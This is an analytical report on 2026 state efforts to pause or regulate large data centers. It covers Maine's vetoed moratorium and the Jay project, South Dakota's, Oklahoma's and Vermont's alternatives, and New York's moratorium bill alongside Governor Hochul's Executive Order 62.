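In her veto letter of April 24, published by the Maine Governor's Office, Mills accepted most of the case for LD 307. "A moratorium is appropriate," she wrote, given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She supported the council's goals and promised to create a similar body by executive order. She objected that the bill did not exempt Jay and said she would have signed it if it had. She also announced that she had signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from the state's business development tax incentives.

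Sachs called the veto "simply wrong" and accused Mills of rejecting the advice of her own task force. That accusation is overstated, because the task force had called for planning, which Mills's council would also do. Sachs and Mills disagreed about whether large data centers could receive permits before the planning was finished.

In the override debate on April 29, Sachs answered the letter's claims about Jay. *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026) reports that she disputed three of them:

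- Mills had written that the project had several permits. Sachs said some of these belonged to an earlier project that was not a data center, and that regulators had not issued others.
- Mills had written that reusing the mill's buildings, water and electrical equipment would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Sachs said her committee had asked for proof that the data center would use little water and energy, and had received none.
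- Mills had written that Jay had worked on the data center project for two years. Sachs said town officials learned of it only after she had introduced her bill.

The last two accounts conflict unless Mills was counting earlier work on redeveloping the mill. Sachs has the stronger case on proof, because it is reasonable to ask a developer who wants an exception to a statewide rule to document its claims. Sachs said Mills had also declined to meet her or provide details. Sachs told the House that her father had worked at the mill, that most of her family still lived in the area, and that its residents deserved "facts, not promises."

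Mills's fairness argument does not depend on every detail of the project. Jay had lost its main employer and already had an industrial site with a large power connection. The moratorium, written with new campuses in mind, would have treated that site like undeveloped land. Sachs replied that the bill protected 1.4 million residents and that Mills had given up that protection for one project and an unproven promise of 100 jobs.

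### The override vote

The House voted 72 to 65 in favor of overriding the veto, but Maine requires two-thirds of the members present. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) puts the requirement at 92 votes, so supporters were 20 short. The override would have failed even if all 13 absent members had voted for it, because it would have had 85 votes and needed 100.

The Senate never voted on the veto of LD 307. A vetoed bill goes first to the chamber where it began, according to Preti Flaherty's *Legislature Finally Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), a law firm's summary of the session. LD 307 began in the House, where the override failed, and LegiScan lists no Senate vote on it after April 14. Some news reports, including Kail's *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*, gave a Senate vote of 20 to 11 alongside the House result. That vote was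 on LD 1911, a bill to seal certain criminal records automatically, which Mills had vetoed the same day as LD 307.

The error makes the Senate appear to have taken a position on the data center veto. The Senate's last vote on LD 307 was 21 to 13 in favor, also short of two-thirds.

### The governor's advisory council

Mills created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on the day of the override vote. Her order, *Executive Order 5* (Mills, 2026), gave it almost the same goals as the council in LD 307 but did not stop any permits. Under the order, the state should reduce risks without "precluding or delaying" responsible development. The order also directed the energy department to start work immediately with the utilities commission on protecting ratepayers from the costs of new lines and new power generation. At the department's request, the commission opened a proceeding to gather information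 on large data centers.

The council has 17 members. Unlike the one in LD 307, it reserves seats for a university and for private companies that represent large electricity users or developers. A research laboratory official and a construction company executive hold the private-sector seats, according to the State of Maine's *Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. Most speakers at its two public listening sessions were worried about data centers, though some also saw risks in turning the industry away, News From The States reported.

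In early December the council released a draft report for public comment. The draft calls for thorough protections and makes recommendations on the environment, energy and the economy (Budion, 2026). The proposed rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026). The council planned to meet again on December 10, and its final report is due by January 29, 2027. The recommendations will have no legal force unless the legislature or state agencies adopt them.

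### Jay, local restrictions and the 2027 session

The Jay project stalled seven weeks after Mills issued a veto meant to protect it. LaFlamme (2026) reports in *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says* that a local official described the plan as on hold, and that Sentinel Data Centers had reportedly said it did not intend to go ahead. The withdrawal supports Sachs's warning that the promised jobs were uncertain, though it does not show that Mills was wrong to seek an exemption.

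JGT2 revived the plan in November (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). The company sought state environmental permits for computing equipment, a new sewer and backup power (McGuire, 2026, *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center*). LD 307 would have blocked these approvals until November 2027. The need for them supports Sachs's claim about missing permits somewhat, although a revised design could require new ones.

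Mills had acknowledged in her executive order that some communities were already pursuing temporary pauses. Wells, North Berwick, Brownfield, Eliot, Peru, Freedom, Sabattus and Wiscasset followed in November, passing local restrictions, much as Grohoski had predicted in April.

Mills leaves office in January 2027. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, is a former House speaker who worked in the Mills administration. As a candidate, Pingree called the veto "unfortunate," and the other Democrats at the same forum agreed that the Jay project was not worth losing the whole moratorium, according to the Midcoast Villager's *Democratic Governor Candidates Break with Mills on Data Centers*. The day after JGT2 submitted its new applications, Pingree, then governor-elect, said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*).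 State regulators may still be reviewing those applications when she takes office.

On November 12, Grohoski and Sophie Warren, a House member who had just won a Senate seat, announced a plan to pursue data center regulation in the new legislature (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Both had supported LD 307. A new moratorium would no longer face Mills's veto, but it would have to pass both chambers again. Without the two-thirds support needed for an emergency law, it would not take effect until 90 days after the legislature adjourned.

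## South Dakota, Oklahoma and Vermont: rules in place of a pause

Maine was one of 15 states where lawmakers introduced bills in the 2025–26 sessions to pause new data centers. The count is from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and appears in the North Dakota Legislative Council's July 2026 memo, *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development*. By July, no governor had signed any of these bills. South Dakota and Oklahoma instead passed laws that allow construction but charge large data centers for the costs they cause. Vermont's legislature passed a broader set of rules, which the governor vetoed.

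### The moratorium bills of 2026

Most of the bills appeared within a few months. *VT Data Center Overview* (McWard, 2026), a February presentation to Vermont legislators, put NCSL's count at six states. The count had reached 14 by June 2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026).

The July memo lists 14 of the 15 states. The other is probably Michigan, which the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) lists. The table covers all of them except Delaware. The proposed moratorium lengths come from the Rockefeller Institute and from OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma is among 12 states considering data center bans* (2026). Most of the outcomes come from ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026).

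| State | Bill | Proposed length | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | HB 1059 | Until December 2028 | Died without a floor vote |
| Maine | LD 307 | Until November 2027 | Passed, then vetoed |
| Maryland | HB 120 | Until the legislature passed rules on building data centers alongside power plants | Died without a floor vote |
| Michigan | HB 5594, HB 5595 | Until April 2027 | Still in committee in June |
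| Minnesota | HF 4888, SF 4298 | Until at least July 2027 | Died without a floor vote |
| New Hampshire | HB 1265 | One year | Died without a floor vote |
| New York | Responsible Data Center Development Act | One year | Passed; the governor ordered a separate pause |
| Oklahoma | SB 1488 | Until November 2029 | Died without a floor vote |
| Pennsylvania | HB 2533 | Three years | Pending |
| South Carolina | H 5286 | Until January 2028 | Still in committee in June |
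| South Dakota | SB 232 | Until June 30, 2027 | Tabled in committee |
| Vermont | S.205 | Until July 2030 | Died when the session ended |
| Virginia | HB 1515 | Until July 2028 at the latest | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | SB 1061, AB 1099 | Until the legislature passed a set of protections | Died without a floor vote |

ION Analytics also counted at least 14 states by mid-June, but its list differs from NCSL's. It leaves out Delaware, Pennsylvania and Virginia, and includes North Carolina, a Missouri bill that covered only St. Louis, and Vermont's H.727, which would not have imposed a pause.

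The bills also covered data centers of different sizes. Virginia's applied to those of 1 megawatt or more, so it would have stopped almost any commercial data center. The bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 megawatts, enough power for more than 80,000 homes.

Bills about electricity prices were more common than moratorium bills from the start. Six weeks into the year, MultiState (2026) found proposals for special rate classes for large users in at least 18 states, three times as many states as NCSL then counted with moratorium bills. By the end of July, legislatures had approved 47 data center bills and resolutions, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut back tax incentives, according to Bernard. A rate law is easier to pass than a pause because it lets a state address complaints about electricity bills while keeping the construction work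 and the property tax revenue.

### South Dakota's tabled moratorium

In January 2026, the Sioux Falls city council rezoned land for a large data center planned by a company called Gemini. The site is near the neighboring city of Brandon, whose residents had no official say. Opponents tried to force a public vote on the rezoning but did not collect enough signatures, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *South Dakota House rejects proposal*.

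The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found no hyperscale data centers operating in the state. The state's largest data center, a cryptocurrency mine in rural Sully County, draws at most 30 megawatts.

That winter, the legislature considered bills to attract data centers as well as bills to restrict them. Business groups wanted tax relief, including a 50-year sales tax exemption on equipment and software. Ryan Budmayr, head of the state chamber of commerce, said the industry would not come to South Dakota unless the state could compete, and pointed to a bitcoin mine that had generated more than $800,000 in tax revenue for a school district in one year. The Senate rejected the last of these proposals 16 to 17. When supporters asked for a second vote the next day, the Senate waited nearly 40 minutes for a missing member whose vote could have produced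 a tie, South Dakota News Watch (2026) reported. Nobody found him, and the bill lost by the same margin.

Senator Taffy Howard, a Republican from Rapid City, sponsored the moratorium, SB 232. It would have stopped the construction or expansion of hyperscale data centers through June 30, 2027, but not projects that had all their final permits and utility agreements before July 1, 2026. An amendment in the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 232* (2026) defined a hyperscale data center as one that met at least two of four tests:

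- It was larger than 250,000 square feet.
- It had a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more.
- Its purpose was to train AI models or do other large-scale machine learning.
- It rented space to users whose identity the operator did not disclose.

Under that definition, the pause would have covered a 40-megawatt site that trained AI models in a very large building, but it might not have covered a 60-megawatt cryptocurrency mine in a small one.

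The Senate State Affairs Committee considered the bill on February 18. A motion to recommend it failed, and a motion to kill it tied 4–4. After a dispute over whether they could vote again, senators tabled the bill 5–3, according to KOTA Radio. Local officials and industry representatives had argued that local governments should decide whether to impose moratoriums.

Liz Tiger of Dakota Rural Action, a conservation group, replied that many residents had turned to the state because they no longer trusted their local governments. She said the Sioux Falls council had voted one way on part of the rezoning, then voted again after people left. Her account explains why local control did not reassure opponents in Sioux Falls, but distrust of that council is a weaker reason for a statewide halt to cover counties that had received no proposal.

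### The Data Center Bill of Rights

The legislature passed SB 135 instead. All 18 sponsors were Republicans, and the final votes were 33–1 in the Senate and 60–7 in the House, according to LegiScan's *SD SB135* (2026). Governor Larry Rhoden signed it on March 24, and it took effect on July 1. The law's full text, in the South Dakota Legislature's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens*, is just over a page long. The law applies to data centers with a peak demand of 10 megawatts or more, enough power for about 8,300 homes.

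The first part of the law requires every electricity provider to have separate terms of service for data centers. Those terms must make a data center repay "all costs fairly attributed" to serving it, including costs that remain if it leaves or greatly reduces its use. Because the law covers any electricity provider, it appears to apply to city-owned utilities, which California's new rates do not cover. The law does not specify how to divide the cost of a power line that serves both a data center and a growing town.

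Under a separate procedure for water, an operator must tell each local water provider how much it expects to use before opening a data center, and the provider must state in writing whether the local supply can support that. A state water board can limit a data center's use after setting aside water for homes and essential public services. The operator must report its use twice a year, and the board must publish the figures. The law does not specify what happens if a water provider finds the supply inadequate.

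The third part bars the state from limiting the power of counties and cities to adopt ordinances "limiting, prohibiting, or otherwise regulating" data centers. A South Dakota county can therefore adopt a moratorium or a permanent ban without the threat that stopped Hood County, Texas. West Virginia's 2025 law, by contrast, limits local power over data centers. A later legislature could repeal South Dakota's protection. The protection also covers the power to refuse data centers more clearly than the power to accept them, so a future statewide pause might not conflict with it.

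A companion law lets the state utilities commission charge data center companies for reviewing their projects, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law* (2026).

### Siting decisions return to the counties

SB 135 leaves counties to decide whether to accept data centers and where to put them, and their decisions have differed. In Lincoln County, which includes the southern part of Sioux Falls, a proposed one-year moratorium died on February 24 because no other commissioner seconded it. The commissioners then voted 3–2 to send the subject to their planning commission, Epp (2026) reported. In August, Commissioner Joel Arends prepared to propose a moratorium again, this time at a joint meeting with the Sioux Falls city council. He also wanted to ban nondisclosure agreements about data center projects, Ryan (2026) reported in *Lincoln County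 Commissioner Wants to Pull Sioux Falls into Data Center Discussion*.

In July, Yankton County's commissioners unanimously agreed to a six-month pause on large data center and cryptocurrency projects, but they still had to vote on the ordinance itself. *Yankton County in SD is latest Siouxland county with data center moratorium* (Hayworth, 2026) describes the decision as part of a regional pattern in which at least 16 Nebraska counties had moratoriums or planned them, and several counties in northwest Iowa had adopted 12-month pauses. In Sully County, by contrast, an official said more data centers would be welcome.

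County control does not help people who live just across a boundary, as Brandon's residents do. A separate bill would have required a data center within a mile of another city or county to get a permit from that government too. The House rejected it 41–21.

The legislature's refusal to grant tax breaks may have stopped more construction than the moratorium would have. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council found that Applied Digital, a data center developer, gave up a proposed hyperscale site in Deuel County because of the lack of incentives. Companies hoping for a better offer have a reason to blame taxes, but Applied Digital did drop the project. Gemini, however, did not change its plans in Sioux Falls.

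Some politicians still want a statewide pause. On September 1, Dakota Broadcasting's *19 Democrats seeking legislative seats sign pledge to seek moratorium* (2026) reported that 19 candidates had promised to seek a one-year moratorium if elected. House minority leader Erin Healy offered a moratorium bill last session, but it failed along party lines. Howard, who is not a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version.

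### Oklahoma's two approaches

Oklahoma's proposed moratorium was longer and also came from a Republican, Senator Kendal Sacchieri of Blanchard. SB 1488 would have stopped construction of data centers of 100 megawatts or more until November 1, 2029. During that time, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, would have studied the centers' effects on water, electricity rates and property values, and where they should be built. Cooper's *Senate Fiscal Summary* estimated that the studies would cost $300,000 to $400,000.

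Sacchieri said in OK Energy Today's *Senator says data center moratorium would give assurances to ratepayers* that "the goal is not to halt progress." She argued that the state should learn more before making irreversible decisions. That is a good reason for a study, but it does not explain why the study needed more than three years, when Maine's council would have had about six months. The Senate sent SB 1488 to two committees on February 3, and the bill died in May without a recorded vote.

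HB 2992, by Representative Brad Boles and Senator Grant Green, both Republicans, had 36 sponsors and co-authors from both parties. Governor Kevin Stitt signed it on May 11. He said Oklahoma was "open for business" and welcomed data centers that covered their costs (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers*, 2026).

The law applies to new data centers, cryptocurrency mines and AI computing sites that contract to add at least 75 megawatts after July 1, 2026. According to the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026), facilities that share one grid connection count together, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting a site into smaller buildings on that connection. Maine's bill had left open whether a developer could do this. The Oklahoma law exempts companies that build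 their own generation on site. These companies may impose fewer costs on other customers, though they might still want the grid as a backup.

Each electricity supplier must have a separate tariff for large-load customers, with contracts of at least ten years. These customers must pay for the wires, poles, substations and power plants they need, according to Lee (2026), *Oklahoma bill pushes grid costs to data center companies*.

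### How the contract terms protect other customers

A utility often has to build before it knows how much electricity a new data center will use. In 2024, AEP Ohio served an area around Columbus with a peak demand of about 4,000 megawatts. Beyond the data centers already planned there, customers had expressed interest in new ones that would need more than 30,000 megawatts, according to OK Energy Today's *PSO parent's proposal focuses on financial risk of power-hungry data centers* (2024). If a utility builds for that demand and the customers do not come, someone still has to pay for the equipment.

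Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines and a substation for one data center, and plans to recover the money at $10 million a year for ten years. The data center closes after four years, leaving $60 million unpaid. If the utility has 500,000 other customers and the regulator lets it recover the loss from them, each will pay $120 on average. (These figures are illustrative and leave out interest.) Large-load terms are meant to prevent that in four steps:

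1. **A signed commitment.** The data center contracts for a set amount of capacity over a minimum period, ten years in Oklahoma. The utility can then plan around a contract instead of an inquiry.
2. **Separate costs.** The utility identifies what it must spend to serve the data center and puts those costs into that customer's rates. Oklahoma's law calls this principle cost causation.
3. **A minimum payment.** The data center pays for most of its contracted capacity even when it uses less. AEP Ohio proposed 90% in 2024, so a customer that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would have paid as if it used 90.
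4. **A charge for leaving.** A data center that closes early pays the costs the utility has not yet recovered. In the example, it would owe the $60 million that would otherwise fall on other customers.

Oklahoma's law requires the terms to cover costs that remain when a customer leaves or reduces its demand, according to BillTrack50's *OK HB2992* (2026). Some tariffs, including the one for Consumers Energy in Michigan, also require collateral because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay.

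A contract can also end before the utility has recovered its costs. If the utility in the example recovered its $100 million over 30 years, about $67 million would remain when a ten-year contract ended, and the data center could leave without paying an early exit charge. Either the tariff has to recover the money faster or the exit terms have to cover the remainder. KCN Online's *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law* describes Oklahoma's contracts as spreading the infrastructure costs over ten years, which would solve much of this problem.

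The state's two largest utilities were already preparing large-load tariffs when Stitt signed the bill. Oklahoma Gas & Electric (OG&E) proposed one in June that would collect a monthly fee and credit the money to other customers if the commission found that large users had harmed them. It would apply only to new customers. Google, which is building three data centers in Muskogee and Stillwater, had signed its own contract with the utility in late April. The contract has some of the same conditions but not the fee, according to KGOU's *OG&E proposes new data center agreement* (2026). An OG&E executive said the tariff would not immediately affect any company.

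### Notice after the land sale

HB 2992 also requires some developers who buy land to notify the commission, the county commissioners and owners of abutting land by certified letter within 60 days after the purchase. A developer who misses the deadline must pay $1,500 for each day of delay. The rule does not apply inside cities or industrial parks.

The Senate had passed a much stricter version that would have required notice to every owner within five miles at least 60 days before the purchase, followed by a public meeting advertised in local newspapers. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmakers to make final changes to data center customer protection bill* (2026) reported that the House rejected the Senate's changes two days later, though Boles did not say which ones had caused the rejection.

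Green, a farmer and rancher, said the final law would keep developers from making deals "behind closed doors without input from local property owners." The letters give neighbors time to act before construction, but they arrive after the sale, and the law does not require a meeting or give neighbors a vote. A family half a mile away would receive no letter unless its land touched the site.

### Vermont's pause and its regulatory bill

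Vermont legislators considered two bills. One, S.205, would have placed a moratorium on new AI data centers of 100 megawatts or more until July 1, 2030, while the state studied their effects. It expired without passing when the two-year legislative session ended on May 29, 2026.

Vermont's H.727, sponsored by Representative Laura Sibilia, would have regulated data centers of 20 megawatts or more and let developers apply to build them as soon as the law took effect. Maine's LD 307 had the same size threshold but would have blocked even projects that met every standard. Both bills were vetoed, and ION Analytics describes both as moratoriums that came close to becoming law.

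The conditions in H.727 were strict. According to James (2026), in *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto*, and the Conservation Law Foundation's *Vermont Legislature Passes One of the Nation's Strongest Data Center Laws* (2026), a developer would have had to:

- obtain a permit under Act 250, Vermont's land use law, wherever in the state the site was. The review covers water, noise, farmland, effects on local services and many other subjects.
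- sign a contract of at least ten years with its utility. The state utility commission would have reviewed it to make sure that other customers benefited.
- generate renewable power on site and accept limits on backup generators that burn fossil fuels.
- make annual payments to help Vermonters, especially those living near the data center, use less fossil fuel.
- meet requirements to protect water supplies.

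These rules might have discouraged developers as effectively as a pause. Vermont is a small market, and some data centers planned elsewhere would use far more electricity than the whole state. A company could reasonably choose a state with fewer requirements. But a developer willing to meet Vermont's conditions could still have built there, while S.205 would have prevented it from building for four years.

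### Governor Scott's veto

The Senate passed H.727 by 26 votes to 3 on May 15, and the House gave final approval on May 20 in a nearly unanimous voice vote. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on May 28.

Scott gave two main reasons for the veto in his letter, published in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*. He wrote that the state already had enough power to prevent harm through Act 250, the utility commission, environmental permits, energy siting rules and local zoning. He also wrote that the bill would set "an unacceptable precedent" for semiconductor plants and other manufacturers that use a lot of electricity, and so might drive jobs and investment to other states. Scott invited legislators to start again from the House's earlier version, with substantial changes.

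Representative Kathleen James, a Democrat who chairs the House energy committee, replied that H.727 regulated "data centers alone." The text of the bill supports her, since a chip factory would not have needed any of the new permits or contracts. Scott was concerned about how investors would interpret the law and what legislators might regulate next, which is harder to prove or disprove.

James also answered the claim that existing law was sufficient. H.727 would have added data centers to the list of projects that always need an Act 250 permit, closing what she called "any possible loophole." She also pointed to the ten-year utility contract, which would have protected ratepayers more directly than zoning or environmental permits can. Scott could reply that the utility commission already had authority over rates, but he does not explain in his letter how the commission would have handled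 a data center that left early.

The House tried to override the veto on May 29, the last day of the session. The vote was 83 to 52, seven short of two-thirds of those voting. Every Republican present sided with Scott, and every Democrat, Progressive and independent present voted to override. James accused the Republicans of changing their votes after the veto. The House had passed the bill almost unanimously by voice vote, so many Republicans must have supported it, but there is no record of how each member voted.

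The session ended that day, so legislators had no time to write the revised bill Scott said he might accept, and Vermont enacted neither the pause nor the new rules.

### Florida and Arizona

Florida and Arizona used other substitutes for a moratorium. Florida's SB 484, enacted in May 2026, bars utilities from passing data center costs on to households and small businesses. Like South Dakota's law, it preserves the power of local governments to reject projects or set stricter standards. It also makes agreements with data center developers public after 12 months of confidentiality, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council, but a developer might have its local approvals by then.

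A budget bill that Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs signed on June 13, 2026, HB 4168, places a three-year moratorium on the state's data center tax credits. Illinois's governor had announced a two-year pause on data center incentives a week earlier, and Ohio's governor had told the state's tax credit authority to stop taking new requests while legislators studied the subject, ION Analytics reports. None of these measures prevents a company from building at its own expense. They are likely to matter most for projects like the one in Deuel County, whose developer was unwilling to proceed without a tax break.

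## New York: a bill from the legislature and an order from the governor

New York has the first statewide data center moratorium to take effect in the United States. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered it on July 14, 2026, less than six weeks after the legislature passed a broader one that she has not signed. Her order pauses some state permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more while regulators study their effects. The bill would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more and add permanent rules on electricity rates, renewable power, wages and payments to host communities. In early December, lawmakers and environmental groups were still asking her to sign it.

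### From a three-year pause to a one-year bill

Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles, both Democrats, first proposed a three-year pause in S.9144. The bill would have required the state to assess the industry's environmental and economic effects and adopt regulations before anyone could build a new data center, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill*. The advocacy group organized a letter of support from more than 100 organizations.

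On June 1, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, introduced a replacement, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly). It combined Krueger's bill with five others (New York State Senate, *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill*, 2026). The new bill shortened the pause to one year and no longer made it depend on new regulations. In exchange, the sponsors wrote many permanent rules into the bill itself.

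Both chambers passed the moratorium bill on June 4, in the final hours of the session, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it, so New York's bill could become the first such law. Members voted largely along party lines, Newsday reported. Democratic leaders said they were responding to local governments and residents who felt overwhelmed by the growth in data centers.

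### The permit halt in the bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing any permit or other approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. The halt would start when the bill becomes law and last one year. It would not apply to renewals or changes of existing permits, or to data centers already under construction when it starts.

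The 20-megawatt limit counts all facilities under common control at the same site, which avoids the gap in Maine's bill. But the halt applies only to the environmental department. Towns could still issue permits, and a project that needed no approval from the department could go ahead.

The exemption for construction depends on the day the bill becomes law, so each month without a signature gives developers more time to break ground. Developers planning sites between 20 and 50 megawatts benefit most, because Hochul's order does not hold back their permits.

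The bill also requires the department to study data centers across the state. The study would cover electricity, water, farmland, electronic waste, public subsidies, and noise levels at regular intervals from each site's property line to half a mile away. The public would have at least 120 days to comment on a draft, with hearings in at least five of the state's nine regions.

The final report would be due 18 months after the bill became law, six months after the end of the halt, so the department could approve large data centers before it finished studying them. The bill's permanent rules would fill some of that gap, but utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new rates fully into effect.

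### The permanent rules

Once the halt ended, the developer of a large data center would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before receiving a state permit. Residents would get 30 days' notice, including the project's expected energy use, water use and wastewater, and any public incentives it had received or applied for. Oklahoma's new law, by comparison, requires only a letter to some neighbors after the developer has bought the land.

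Utilities, including city-owned ones, would have to place large data centers in a separate rate class for electricity, gas and water. Rates for that class would cover the full cost of serving it, as under a large-load tariff.

The bill also addresses a cost that remains even when a data center pays for its own lines and substations. If demand grows faster than supply, the market price of electricity rises for everyone. Suppose new data centers raised that price by $2 per megawatt-hour; a household using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $21 more. Each year, the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, would have to work out how much of any increase large data centers had caused and charge it to them. To do that, it would have to estimate what the price would have been without them. Fuel costs and weather also affect prices, so data center companies could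 easily dispute the estimate.

Data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to get one-third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. They would also have to generate as much renewable power on site as feasible. These requirements would apply to data centers already operating, which the permit halt would not affect. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, reports that the bill might also affect existing sites that use a lot of water for cooling.

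A new large data center, or an existing site that added 20 megawatts or more, would have to pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents of its host community, and for infrastructure such as broadband and drinking water systems. It would also have to pay for any measures needed to prevent harm to local water supplies and sewers. The commission would set the amounts after hearing from the community.

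The labor rules would apply to data centers of 5 megawatts or more. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, the standard local rates for each trade, unless a union agreement already covered the project. They would also have to employ apprentices or other trainees and use iron and steel made in the United States.

### What Executive Order 62 does

Hochul's order directs the environmental department to hold applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center that uses, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. A permit is discretionary when officials judge whether to grant it and on what conditions, rather than only checking that the applicant meets a fixed list of requirements. The order also covers discretionary approvals, licenses and similar forms of permission (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

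The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. It does not affect local permits, according to *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a comparison of the order and the bill by the law firm DLA Piper.

An application can avoid the pause only if the department declared it complete before July 14, meaning that it contained the information needed for a full review. A developer who applied in June but had not yet submitted a required study by that date has to wait.

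This test can produce different results from the bill's exemption for construction. Suppose a 100-megawatt project broke ground in May but still needs a state permit, and its application was incomplete in July. The order delays that permit, while the bill would let the department issue it. Now suppose another project of the same size had a complete application in July but has not started construction. The order allows the department to approve it, while the bill would stop it for a year. The bill is broader overall, but some developers would be better off under it.

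The order also gave several agencies work to do on costs and community benefits:

- Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had 60 days to write a framework to help local governments negotiate with developers over local investment, hiring and wages.
- The Department of Public Service, which supports the utility commission, had 60 days to form a working group on connecting data centers to the grid.
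- The same department must consider ways to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. One possibility is a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, with upfront payments from data centers and an insurance pool for equipment that a departing customer no longer pays for.
- The environmental department must assess whether the state needs new rules for large water users.

Developers can keep preparing projects during the pause. TeraWulf, for example, scheduled an open house for December 1 about its proposed data center in Lansing, New York.

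### When the pause ends

The order lasts until the Department of Public Service submits a final generic environmental impact statement and its findings. Most environmental impact statements examine one project, but a generic statement covers a policy or a category of projects so that officials do not have to study the same effects for every application. The order requires this one to cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities.

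Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order does not limit the pause to one year, although Hochul said it would last "up to one year." Unless Hochul changes the order, the pause ends when the department finishes, whether that is before or after July 14, 2027.

Under the terms DLA Piper describes, permits can resume once the department completes the statement and its findings, even if new electricity rates or water rules are not in force. S.9144 would have kept the pause in place until they were.

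### What only a statute can do

The table compares the bill with the order.

| Subject | Bill (S10642/A11560) | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered by the halt | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| State permits held | All environmental department approvals | Discretionary environmental permits |
| Projects allowed to continue | Those already under construction | Those with complete applications |
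| End of the halt | One year after the bill becomes law | When the state issues its final study and findings |
| Agency in charge of the study | Environmental department | Department of Public Service |
| Electricity costs | Separate rates required by June 2030 | Agencies must consider protections |
| Renewable power | Required shares from 2030 | No required share |
| Community benefits | Developers must pay | Framework to help towns negotiate |
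| Wages | Prevailing wages required from 5 megawatts | A subject for negotiation |

A governor can tell state agencies how to use the powers they already have, so Hochul could ask the environmental department to hold applications and the Department of Public Service to study the industry. Only a statute can create new legal duties for private companies, such as paying prevailing wages on a private construction project or buying heat pumps for a town's residents. Ending the sales tax exemption for data centers, which Hochul has discussed with lawmakers, also requires a statute.

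New York law already lets electric utilities create separate rate classes based on how much power a customer uses and for what purpose, if the commission approves. The commission could therefore adopt much of the bill's rate plan on its own. The bill would require it to do so by a deadline, and a future commission could not drop the requirement without a change in the law.

A statute is also harder to undo than the order, which Hochul or a later governor can withdraw at any time. To repeal a statute, the legislature must pass a bill and either get the governor's signature or override a veto.

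### Why Hochul acted

Before July, Hochul had said that municipalities should make decisions about data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Her order keeps part of that position, since towns retain their zoning powers and get help negotiating with developers. But it cites concerns including grid reliability, rising costs for customers and fresh water use, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). A town cannot manage the first two through zoning. Kate Boicourt, the Environmental Defense Fund's state director, also favored statewide standards over separate municipal rules.

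Hochul explained the moratorium by saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" or damage to water supplies (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

She also had political reasons to act in July. She was running for re-election, and the legislature had passed a bill that she would eventually have to sign or veto. The day before the order, more than 100 groups urged her to sign the bill, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups to Gov. Hochul* (2026). The order let her offer voters a moratorium before the election, but with a higher size limit than the bill's and without its mandatory payments or renewable power targets.

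Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a supporter of the bill, called the governor's order a good first step, but "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents." Two weeks after the signing, French (2026) reported in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* that legislators also wanted a continuing role in writing the rules. In late August, Gonzalez set out to visit more than a dozen existing and proposed data center sites to build support for her bill.

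Others objected to any pause. President Trump said the order would harm the US economy. Mark McManus, president of a national union of plumbers and pipefitters, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs." The bill's wage and apprenticeship rules would improve the terms of those jobs but would not create any during the year when no new permits are issued.

### How much construction there is to stop

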